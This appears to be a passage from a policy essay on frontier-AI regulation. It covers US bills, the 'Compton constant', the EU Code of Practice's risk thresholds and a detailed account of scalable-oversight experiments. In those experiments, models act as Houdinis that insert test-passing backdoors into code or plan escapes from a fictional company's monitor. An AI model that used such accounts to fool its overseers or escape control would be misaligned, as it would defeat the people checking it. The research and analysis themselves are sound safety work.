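The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the same month, comes closer to a general system of oversight. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), a new under secretary of commerce could license independent organisations to assess AI companies, and the commerce secretary could suspend development if a company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power to suspend development leaves the burden of proof with the government, and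 officials might not recognise an imminent catastrophe in time to stop it.

In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a permanent ban on superintelligence. Their summary defined it to include systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance", so the ban would also cover most of what others call AGI. Their campaign shares an aim and some speakers with FLI's, but their plan is stricter than FLI's Superintelligence Statement, which sets conditions for lifting its prohibition. Because their ban would be permanent, a developer could not get it lifted by proving a system safe.

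Senate negotiators were discussing a more conventional bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reported that Senator Amy Klobuchar was preparing a bill under which developers would test models with government experts, and that the Republican Ted Cruz hoped it would gain support. Representative Ro Khanna wanted a new agency like those for nuclear power and aviation. Russell has used both comparisons for years, but so have many others, including Amodei, who compared AI models with cars and aeroplanes in 2023.

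President Trump was unconvinced, writing on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. His administration had introduced a voluntary security review of advanced models in August, but its details remained unclear.

### The White House accord and the bills of December

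On 29 September Trump signed an accord on AI with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* reports that the accord is voluntary and that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". The accord falls under demonstrated safety at best, and no law requires a company to stop if an auditor objects. FLI's president had already said of a White House executive order in June that "voluntary frameworks are not enough".

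The administration's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, as *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December. A company that wants the government's goodwill has reason to comply, though a future president could drop the arrangement.

Hashim and colleagues also described three serious bills on frontier AI. Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had released a draft SAFE AI Act, and Trahan had revised the Frontier Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

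The MONITOR Act comes closest of these to FLI's position on the burden of proof, because it would require approval before developers could release a model. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, which suggests that companies already have less freedom than the word "voluntary" implies. In 2023 Tegmark asked the Senate to require licences before deployment, and he asked again for an FDA-style system ten weeks before the bill appeared. The bill closely resembles his proposals, but Blumenthal, Bengio and Altman had also proposed licences, so the resemblance doesn't show who influenced Schiff.

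None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. In July, the original Frontier Act would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision would instead set a federal minimum, so states could still require more evidence from developers.

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under a divided government (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans.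 They would then need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

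## The Compton constant as an estimate of losing control of AI

None of the American bills sets a limit on the probability of losing control of an AI system. A government that set one would need an estimate to compare with it. In May 2025, Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate such an estimate, which he calls the *Compton constant*, the probability that a race to AGI ends in humans losing control. He estimated it at 90%, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025).

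Tegmark and three of his students at MIT had just written *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which used four games to measure how often a weaker AI model can successfully oversee a stronger one. The measurements are useful, but they don't establish a 90% chance of losing control of AI outside the games.

### What Arthur Compton may have said

Atomic bombs get their energy by splitting heavy atoms. Very light atoms release energy when they fuse, which happens only at extremely high temperatures like those an atomic bomb would produce. According to Nautilus, the physicist Arthur Compton later recalled that J. Robert Oppenheimer, a fellow leader of the Manhattan Project, had told him during the war that a bomb might therefore set off a runaway reaction in the hydrogen of the oceans or the nitrogen of the air.

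Compton described the conversation to the novelist Pearl Buck, who published it in *The American Weekly* in 1959. He said it would have been better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Accounts of the interview disagree about the odds he gave. According to Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Buck reported that Compton approved Trinity, the first nuclear test, after calculating odds of "slightly less" than one in three million. PJ Media's *Robert Oppenheimer and the Time He Thought That Detonating the A Bomb* (2025) gives three in a million, nine times as high, and presents it as the limit Compton set for going ahead. Engels and colleagues put his estimate at less than three in 100,000, another ten times higher, and call the story "apocryphal".

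If Compton's number was a limit on acceptable risk, he could have chosen it without calculating anything. The Compton constant, however, is supposed to be an estimate of the probability of losing control of AI, so a government that calculated it perfectly would still have to decide how much risk justifies stopping a project.

In 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated the figure of three in a million in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, replied that there was "never any possibility" of a thermonuclear chain reaction in the atmosphere, as Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts. In a 1991 interview cited in Inside Science's article of the same title, he said the wartime calculations had shown the idea to be "incredibly impossible". Horgan writes in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and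 the Doomsday Hypothesis* that Compton "allegedly" gave Buck the figure.

Bethe gave his physical reasons in an article that the *Bulletin* put online in 2020. He explained that a bomb contains much inert material, which keeps its surroundings far cooler than its core, and that nuclear reactions become far less probable as the temperature falls. Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski went further in a report quoted in *Forestalling atmospheric ignition*, concluding that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started", however hot a section of the atmosphere becomes. Their main reason was that the heated air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it.

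The physicists therefore relied mainly on an argument from physical law. They could have made a mistake in it, but it is unclear how anyone would turn that possibility into a figure like three in a million. Trinity is probably a better precedent for Tegmark's 2023 demand that harm be physically impossible than for his later request for a percentage.

### Rating the Guard and the Houdini

Engels and colleagues study *scalable oversight*, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. Many AI researchers hope it will let people control systems too capable to check directly. The paper treats oversight as a game between a *Guard*, usually the weaker model, and a *Houdini*, which tries to get past it.

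The researchers rate the players with the Elo system, which chess federations use. If the Guard's rating is $E_G$ and the Houdini's is $E_H$, the Guard wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}} .$$

Equal ratings give 50%. If the Guard is 400 points behind, the exponent is 1 and

$$p = \frac{1}{1+10} \approx 9\% .$$

At 800 points behind, the Guard wins about one game in a hundred.

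Each model gets two ratings for each game, one as a Guard and one as a Houdini, because a model may be good at catching deception and poor at deceiving. Engels and colleagues then compare these ratings with the model's general capability, as measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

They expect the link between general capability $g$ and skill at a game to follow three straight lines:

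$$E(g)=\begin{cases}E_1 & \text{if } g\le g_1\\ E_1+\alpha(g-g_1) & \text{if } g_1<g<g_2\\ E_2 & \text{if } g\ge g_2 .\end{cases}$$

Below $g_1$ a model is too weak to play meaningfully, and above $g_2$ more general capability doesn't improve its play. In between, the slope $\alpha$ is how many points of skill a model gains per point of general capability. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 for Houdinis, a model with 400 more points of general capability gains only 200 points as a Houdini. The Guard's chance at a gap of 400 points in general capability can therefore be much higher or lower than 9%.

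Engels and colleagues first tested this shape on a counting game. Two players take turns counting, saying one to four numbers each turn, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then stopping at 6, 11 and 16. The models wrote programs to play for them. Weak models often failed to follow the rules, performance rose roughly linearly among better models, and the best played perfectly.

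A few models didn't fit the pattern. Engels and colleagues suspect that some models get high Chatbot Arena ratings because people like their answers, even though the models aren't more intelligent. The same problem could affect all the other results in the paper, since they use these ratings to measure general capability.

### Mafia, debate, faulty code and a pretend escape

In *Mafia*, one model secretly plays a criminal among five villagers. The criminal eliminates a player each night, and each day the survivors talk and vote someone out. The villagers, who act as the Guards, win if they remove the criminal in time. Both sides played better as general capability rose, but the villagers improved faster.

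In *Debate*, two Houdinis argue opposite sides of a question for three rounds. The Guard judges the debate and has to pick the correct side without seeing the source text. On the main set of questions, more capable judges did better, and the debaters' capability made little difference. Engels and colleagues find this promising because it suggests that a good judge could remain effective against very persuasive systems. On another set, BoolQ, neither the debaters' nor the judge's performance changed much with capability. The researchers assume that the debaters really oppose each other, though advanced systems might cooperate to fool the judge.

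In *Backdoor Code*, the Houdini changes a working program so that it still passes its tests but gives a different answer for one particular input. The Guard then has to say whether the program contains a hidden fault. More capable Houdinis won more often because they were more likely to produce a fault that worked at all, not because they hid their faults better. Even the strongest barely won half their games against the weakest Guards, and being more capable helped the Guards little. Most of the successful faults would have been obvious to a human reviewer.

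*Wargames* most closely resembles a loss of control. One model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and another plays its monitor. For five simulated months, each sends a list of five actions to a third model, the narrator, which decides what happens and, at the end, whether the AI has escaped. More capable models did better as monitors but not as escapers. The escapers often won, but Engels and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because a model that can describe an escape may not be able to carry one out.

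### A chain of overseers

The paper's main proposal for closing a large gap is *nested scalable oversight*. People start with a model they trust, use it to oversee a slightly stronger one, and then trust that one to oversee the next. Every link has to hold, so the probabilities multiply. If both sides gain one point of skill for each point of general capability, and the chain has $n$ equal steps, the chance of success is

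$$p(n)=\left(1+10^{(\Delta/n-a)/400}\right)^{-n},$$

where $\Delta$ is the total gap in general capability and $a$ is the Guard's advantage when the two players are equally capable.

With a gap of 400 points and no advantage for the Guard, one step succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps have a deficit of 200 points each and succeed 24% of the time, so the whole chain succeeds only 6% of the time. If the game favours the Guard by 400 points, the chain becomes worthwhile:

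| Steps | Chance that every Guard wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 58% |
| 3 | 56% |
| 4 | 52% |

Each extra step makes the individual contests easier but adds another chance of failure. Engels and colleagues find the same trade-off more generally. Chains help most when the game favours the Guard, and in those games the best number of steps rises with the gap.

A chain can't do much unless the Guard has that advantage. With a gap of 400 points, the Guard would need an advantage of about 3,500 points to bring the failure rate down to one in a hundred million, the annual limit Russell later demanded for loss of control, even if oversight took place only once a year.

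Engels and colleagues then applied the method to the slopes and starting points they had measured in the four games. The April 2025 version of the paper gives success rates at a 400-point gap of between 9.8% for Wargames and 51.4% for Debate. The conference listing of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* has slightly different figures for the later version:

| Game | Side that gains more from general capability | Success rate at a 400-point gap |
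|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guard | 9.4% |

The differences between versions are too small to matter. Even the best success rate, 51.7% for the whole chain, is hardly reassuring, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right in half of all single debates.

The 400-point figures are also extrapolations. The fifteen models in the experiments had general ratings between about 1,100 and 1,380, so no Guard faced a Houdini 400 points above it. The researchers extended their fitted lines beyond the data and assumed that neither side's skill levels off, even though they expect skill to level off at some point in any game.

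### From a lost game to 90%

Tegmark told The Guardian that it isn't enough for companies to say "we feel good about it", and that they "have to calculate the percentage". The newspaper reported that he had done a calculation like Compton's and found a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat, but it did not give the steps. The closest figures in the paper are the failure rates in Backdoor Code and Wargames, both about 90%. If the number comes from there, Tegmark could equally have used the failure rate in Debate, which is 48%.

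In the paper, Engels and colleagues define the Compton constant more narrowly than Tegmark does, as the probability that superintelligence escapes human control in one instance of nested oversight. They don't estimate it, but say their method could do so once someone applies it to more realistic settings. They leave open whether nested oversight will work, and note that experts' current estimates range from negligible to high enough that loss of control would be the default outcome.

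One reason the game results don't carry over is that the researchers told every Houdini to play against the Guard. A real system might not try to escape, or other safeguards might stop it after the overseer had failed. For one system, the probability of losing control is roughly

$$P(\text{it tries})\times P(\text{oversight fails}\mid\text{it tries})\times P(\text{other safeguards fail}\mid\text{both}).$$

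The paper provides evidence only about the middle term. Suppose it is 90%, as in Wargames. If there is a 50% chance that the system tries to escape and a 25% chance that the other safeguards also fail, the overall probability is about 11%. For it to reach about 90%, both of those events would have to be almost certain.

Tegmark could answer that a race to AGI would involve many systems. If each of twenty systems had an independent 11% chance of escaping permanently, the chance that at least one escaped would be about 90%, so his estimate isn't absurd. But it would then depend on the number of systems, how independent they are and how many safeguards each company uses, none of which the paper measures.

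The assumed gap matters just as much. In an even game with one step of oversight, a 100-point gap gives a failure rate of 64%, while a 400-point gap gives 91%. The paper doesn't show how large the gap will be when companies build superintelligence. They might reduce it by improving their overseers or holding back a new model, although competition makes holding back less likely.

Some of the simplifications could make the risk look too low. Engels and colleagues only asked the models to be deceptive, and a model trained to deceive might be better at it. They also treat each link in the chain as independent, but an overseer that had been fooled once might pass the mistake on to the next. A system with thousands of chances to escape would also need to succeed only once.

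The paper does have a way to deal with repeated risks. If each instance of oversight fails with probability $p$, and there is one every $\tau$ years, the chance of still being in control after $t$ years is

$$P(t)=(1-p)^{t/\tau}.$$

(The printed version has a minus sign in the exponent, which would make the chance of keeping control grow over time.) With a 1% risk each month, people would have an even chance of losing control within six years. Engels and colleagues therefore propose estimating a "control half life" as well as the Compton constant, since a government could lengthen the half life by making dangerous occasions rarer. The half life seems more useful to a regulator than a single probability for the whole future.

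### Should governments use such numbers?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticised this kind of estimate in their 2024 newsletter essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The essay is mainly about human extinction, a narrower outcome than loss of control, but most of its argument applies to both. They argue that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past cases, a reliable theory or personal judgement, and that all three fail for AI.

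Insurers can predict car accidents because they have records of similar drivers. There are no similar cases for superintelligence, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual substitutes, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, reveal nothing about it. The blogger titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from deaths caused by today's AI would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but only because it would leave out the future technology people are worried about.

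Theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but astronomers have counted thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out how often a huge one should happen. Engels and colleagues are attempting something similar by measuring small contests and extrapolating to a large one. This is better than a bare guess, but less reliable than calculating an asteroid's energy from its size, because the outcome also depends on the AI's goals and the safeguards a company has installed.

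That leaves judgement, and judgements vary widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. The participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

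Track records can't easily show who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event, and another who also knows it but never forecasts below 1%. If the two forecast different events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better under a common scoring rule. If they forecast the same events, it would take roughly a hundred thousand, which is still far more than anyone could make. A forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million can therefore keep an excellent reputation.

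Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who fear AI are more likely to study its risks. Guessing high is also safer for forecasters because, under the same scoring rule, the penalty is unlimited if they call an event impossible and it then happens. The suspicion is plausible, although AI researchers who want to keep building have a reason to guess low.

Their political objection is stronger. A government that restricts open models burdens people who did nothing wrong, and it owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. Tegmark's calculated figure of 90% is not such a justification unless he publishes the calculation.

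Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, disagreed with Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, arguing that probabilities for unique or rare events can be useful for policy. A summary posted with it gives two of her reasons, which are that stated probabilities let people track who predicts AI progress accurately and that they complement other tools such as scenario planning. Tracking accuracy works well for questions that will have an answer next year, such as whether a model will pass a certain test, but it helps little with the Compton constant because nobody could check the forecasts after a permanent loss of control.

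Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, asked whether the uncertainty also weakens the critics' position, since if the forecasts are worthless, critics can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. He would accept policies that make sense across a range of estimates. This seems right, and it weakens the case for a single official number more than the case for doing the calculation.

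The best reason to do the calculation is that it lets others examine its assumptions. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates's entry in an essay contest, put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%. Bates warned that this average was misleading, because some of the probabilities he multiplied were uncertain by several orders of magnitude. His figure and Tegmark's differ by a factor of more than 50, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint. But if both men set out every step, readers could at least see whether they disagree about the AI's motives, the strength of the safeguards or the number of attempts.

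AI companies could start by publishing what they can measure: how often their monitoring catches a model told to evade it, how much more capable that model is than the monitor, and how the failure rate changes as the capability gap grows. They would have to state their guesses about everything else separately. A regulator who thought the assumed gap was too small could then redo the calculation with a larger one. The result still wouldn't meet the quantitative standard, because it wouldn't be a justified upper bound, but it would be harder to dismiss than a number from an interview.

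Tegmark hoped that several companies would calculate the constant and reach a consensus, which he thought would create the "political will" for global safety rules. Seven months later, Russell, one of Tegmark's closest allies, was still complaining that the heads of AI companies could neither justify nor improve their figures. If Congress passed Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, government testers would study the likelihood of loss of control, which could lead to an official estimate.

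## Quantitative risk thresholds in the EU Code of Practice

European law already requires part of the calculation Tegmark wanted. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply, commits companies to estimating both for every systemic risk they identify, including loss of control. But each company decides how much risk is acceptable, and neither the estimate nor the limit has to be a number.

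### A voluntary route to a legal duty

Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they have to obey the Act either way. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance by other means. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that even following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

The safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk, while the chapters on transparency and copyright apply to general-purpose models broadly. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, a tenth of the figure in SB 1047 and a hundredth of Aguirre's proposed cap. The European Commission can add other models that are just as capable.

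The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules, appointed independent experts to write the Code. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, and Yoshua Bengio chaired the one on technical safeguards. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a first consultation drew 427 submissions, and surveys on the first two drafts drew 354 and 336. The chairs also held separate workshops for the companies the Code would cover.

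### How the limit changed between drafts

The European Commission published the first draft of the Code on 14 November 2024 (*Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). Under this draft, a company would identify how its model could cause each risk, "as well as the probability of such risks materialising". It would then sort dangerous capabilities and other sources of risk into "tiers of severity". At least one tier would have to mark the point where risk became "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards". Safeguards would have to keep risk below that point, and the company would explain how it planned to reduce risk further.

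The European Commission's first draft left the tiers undecided. Its list of open questions included whether a standard was already forming and whether "severity" was the right word for something that also involved probability. The draft also contained a possible way around the limit, since a company could set out when it would continue despite having met its own conditions for stopping, for instance after presenting a cost-benefit analysis.

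The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published on 19 December, came closest of the drafts to setting a common limit. Every identified risk would have a tier at which it was "unacceptable", at least without adequate safeguards. Companies could define tiers by capabilities, harmful scenarios or expected harm, among other things, but where possible the tiers were to be "clearly defined on a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". Companies would also follow any guidance from the AI Office, including on "the choice of unacceptable level of risk". This would have let a public authority influence the numerical threshold that FLI's own policy papers did not specify.

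The many percentages in the second draft measured companies' procedures, not the level of risk. For example, 100% of identified risks should have an unacceptable tier, and 80% of the evaluations used for the highest tier should be state of the art. A company could have met the first target while tolerating a one in ten chance of disaster. Risk estimates could be "quantitative as well as qualitative".

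The third draft, from March 2025, dropped the performance indicators. Companies would keep risks "within acceptable levels" and compare the results of their analysis with criteria chosen in advance. The legal publisher Lexis+ said the change asked companies to define how they would judge whether safeguards had made a risk acceptable. The chairs' drafting principles included "avoiding unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics".

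The final text of 10 July 2025 requires a company's tiers for the main risks to be measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities", which are a proxy for risk. The tiers "may additionally incorporate" estimates of the risk itself, but this is optional.

| Version | Limit | Form of the risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | A tier where risk is "intolerable" without safeguards | Includes probability; no set format |
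| December 2024 | An "unacceptable" tier for each risk, on a common scale where possible | Quantitative or qualitative |
| March 2025 | The company's own acceptance criteria | Must address probability and severity |
| July 2025 | Capability tiers and the company's own acceptance criteria | Quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative |

### What a signatory now has to show

Under the final Code, a company estimates "the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk. Samwald and colleagues give three examples of an acceptable format: a single word such as "moderate", a pair of phrases such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", or a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros. A company that writes only "moderate" must still use state-of-the-art methods to reach that estimate.

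The company then decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. Signatories "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using the model if they have found the risks acceptable. Otherwise they must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and repeat the assessment. The text no longer lets signatories use a cost-benefit analysis to continue after a failed assessment, though a company could still include benefits in its definition of "acceptable".

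The final version also requires a *safety margin*, which the second draft had mentioned only in connection with safeguards for unacceptable tiers. The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and allow for limits, changes and uncertainties in the risk, the assessment and the safeguards. For example, a company must consider that its tests may have missed some of the model's capabilities, or that attackers may disable its safeguards. The Code does not set the size of the margin, and it is unclear how a company would apply one to a risk described only as "moderate".

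Other provisions are easier to enforce. Before releasing a model, the company must send the AI Office a report that gives a detailed justification for accepting the risks, the margins it used, and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. If a company accepts a risk because no terrorist group has the necessary laboratory skills, and a group then acquires them, the AI Office can cite the company's own report to show that the justification no longer holds.

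The final text replaced the "unacceptable" tier with a requirement to define at least one tier "that has not been reached by the model". If a company has three tiers and its new model reaches the third, it must define a fourth. It can still release the model if it can justify the risk at tier three. This ensures that there is always a tier above the current model, but it does not commit the company in advance to a tier that its models will never reach.

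The duty covers development as well as release, which improves on FLI's 2025 tiers, where the bound on risk applied only at deployment. Companies have to run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, but they can leave the full assessment until just before release. An unreleased model like the one behind the Hugging Face attack could therefore do damage before its full assessment was complete.

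### Whose requests survived?

FLI published its official policy in February 2025, while the Code was being drafted. FLI wanted national authorities to judge whether a powerful model's risk was below an authorised level, and to require a formal proof for AGI. The Code contains neither requirement, but it lists "techniques that provide high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees concerning the model's behaviour" among the safety measures a company might use.

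That phrase is the clearest trace of the campaign's ideas in European policy. The first draft's brief list of safety measures had nothing like it. The Code doesn't record who proposed it. Bengio is a plausible candidate, because he chaired the group on technical safeguards and had co-written the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI with Tegmark and Russell. The phrase is only one of eight examples, alongside filtering training data and teaching a model to refuse requests, and a company can ignore it without breaking any commitment.

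SaferAI, where Murray and colleagues developed their risk models, had also published its preferred method by February 2025. It wanted companies to state the level of risk they would tolerate and derive their capability thresholds from that level. The final Code permits this approach but does not require it.

In the first draft, any safety report a company gave the AI Office had to be the same one the company used for its own decision. According to the drafters' notes, which don't name them, some respondents called this onerous and thought it could backfire, because legal departments might insist on approving research into systemic risks before staff could begin. In December, the drafters replaced the rule with a request for the reasoning behind each decision. As a result, the AI Office may read a justification written for it, which could differ from the discussion that led to the release.

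The drafters added the detailed measures on tiers partly because other respondents found the proposed company frameworks unclear. In their notes, the drafters describe the second draft as a search for compromises between companies and civil society. This evidence does not show who persuaded them to abandon the common scale.

Hugging Face publicly supported part of the change. *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, welcomed the measure on acceptance criteria because it would make release decisions more transparent. The company objected to two categories of systemic risk and to weaker transparency requirements overall, which it thought would hurt smaller organisations.

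Larger companies mostly made broader complaints in public. In July 2025, Meta said the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. That month, the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to delay major parts of the Act for two years. Neither complaint was specifically about numerical limits, which the final Code did not impose.

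### From a tolerated probability to a test score

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how to derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold. A regulator or company first decides how much risk to tolerate. It then models the steps by which an AI system could lead to harm and works out which capabilities would push the risk above that limit. It can use the same model to work out how strong the safeguards must be.

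Suppose a regulator tolerates a one in 100,000 chance per year that a given AI model leads to a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people and would otherwise have failed. For small probabilities, the added risk is roughly

$$R = a \times u \times f,$$

where $a$ is the number of serious attempts per year by groups that would use the model, $u$ is how much the model increases the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $f$ is the fraction of groups that get past the safeguards. Without safeguards, $f$ is 1.

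Assume there are two attempts a year. Assume also that experts have linked $u$ to the model's score on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Test score | Increase in chance of success ($u$) | Annual risk without safeguards | Groups the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500,000 | None |
| 50% | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 100,000 | None (exactly at the limit) |
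| 70% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 99 in 100 |
| 90% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100 | 999 in 1,000 |

The capability threshold is therefore a score of 50%. Above that, the company needs safeguards, and the required strength rises with the score. For each new model, staff can then run the test, find the row for its score and check the safeguards, without having to estimate the probability of an attack again.

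If the company allows a safety margin for mistakes by aiming for a tenth of the tolerated risk, its working limit becomes one in a million. The model that scored 30% exceeds this limit, so the threshold moves below 30%. The safeguards for a model that scores 70% would then have to stop 999 groups in 1,000.

The last column refers to whole groups, which can try repeatedly to get past the safeguards. A filter that blocks 99% of dangerous requests may not satisfy the third row, because a group that makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attackers also learn from their failures. A regulator would need to test the safeguards against persistent people, which is slower and more expensive than counting blocked prompts.

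### How much risk would other industries accept?

The limit of one in 100,000 was arbitrary, and precedents don't narrow the choice much. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of official limits on the annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people. Britain's Health and Safety Commission accepted one in a million for the transport of dangerous substances. The Swiss environment office's limit for fixed installations and tunnels was 100,000 times stricter, at one in 100 billion.

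In the example, a model that scores 70% would need safeguards that stop all but one group in 1,000 to meet the British figure, and all but one in 100 million to meet the Swiss figure. By the $3/n$ rule used earlier, if about 3,000 independent groups of attackers all failed, the result would support the British requirement with 95% confidence. The Swiss requirement would take 300 million groups, so the company would need evidence other than testing. A regulator that copied a limit from another industry could therefore end up with a demanding rule or an impossible one, depending on the industry.

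The total risk allowed also depends on whether a limit applies to each danger separately or to all of them together. American regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch, then replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three, which hardly changed the total. But if an AI regulator allowed a one in 100,000 annual risk for each danger and each model, the total would grow with every release. The final Code names four risks that every covered company must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. If seven companies each offered three models and used the full allowance for all four risks, the combined annual risk could approach one in 1,200.

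The Code requires companies to consider each model's overall risk, which a list of separate capability thresholds would miss. A company can at least add up probabilities, but it has no obvious way to tell whether four risks rated "moderate" are still moderate in total.

Koessler and colleagues point out that a twelve-month window for assessing risk would suit companies' annual planning but might miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

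### Should the number decide?

Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle, but that capability thresholds work better in practice, at least for now. A risk threshold concerns what people care about and allows a company to treat different dangers consistently. Without one, a company might unknowingly accept a hundred times more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons because it chose the two capability thresholds separately. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for managers to decide, after an expensive training run, that whatever risk they have found is acceptable.

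Their main objection is the familiar one that nobody can estimate AI risks reliably. They add that the relevant information is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about terrorists and weak points in infrastructure. In the example, if both $a$ and $u$ could be ten times higher than assumed, the true risk could be 100 times higher, even though the table looks precise.

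A binding limit also gives developers an incentive to produce low estimates. A manager who needs a result below one in 100,000 can find a reason to halve several uncertain inputs, and the final figure will seem more objective than the choices behind it. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates and involve outside assessors. Regulators could also assign each step of the estimate to a different assessor, so that the person estimating how easily a group could acquire a pathogen doesn't know how the answer will affect the release decision.

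They conclude that a risk threshold should "inform, but not determine" decisions. Companies would use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those. A company could also compare its risk estimate with the risk threshold directly. If the estimate exceeded the threshold, the company might have to tell its board or a regulator, or run further tests. They would give risk thresholds more weight as risk estimates improve.

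This is less than FLI wants, since a company could exceed the limit and still get permission to release. It also gives the company some discretion when it has the strongest reason to abuse it. But a strict rule based on a bad estimate could allow a dangerous model as easily as it could block a safe one. Giving an outside regulator the final decision, as the paper allows, seems a reasonable answer to both problems. The Code instead only requires companies to describe whether governments or other outsiders have a say in their decisions.

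The Code's reliance on capability tiers resembles the paper's recommendation, and Markus Anderljung, one of the paper's three authors, was a vice-chair of the drafting group on governance. It is therefore plausible that the paper had some influence on the Code. However, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already used capability thresholds by mid-2024, so the drafters could have taken the idea from existing practice. They also left out a major part of the recommendation, which was to define a risk threshold first and use it to help set the capability thresholds.

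The baseline for measuring risk is also disputed. For dangers that exist without AI, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the risk a model adds. But if each company compares its model with what competitors already offer, every release can look harmless because the last one was nearly as dangerous. The Code applies a version of this reasoning to security, exempting a company from the chapter's rules on protecting a model from theft if a more capable model is already available for anyone to download. Guarding the weaker model closely would make little sense, but the exemption means that one company's decision to publish a model can lower the requirements for others.

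### SaferAI's paired indicators

SaferAI's February 2025 framework ties capability thresholds more firmly to a tolerated level of risk. A company first sets its *risk tolerance*, preferably as a probability and a severity. It then chooses a *key risk indicator*, such as a test score, and a *key control indicator*, such as the share of attackers that safeguards stop. The company must show that whenever the risk indicator reaches a certain level, the control indicator is high enough to keep risk within the tolerance.

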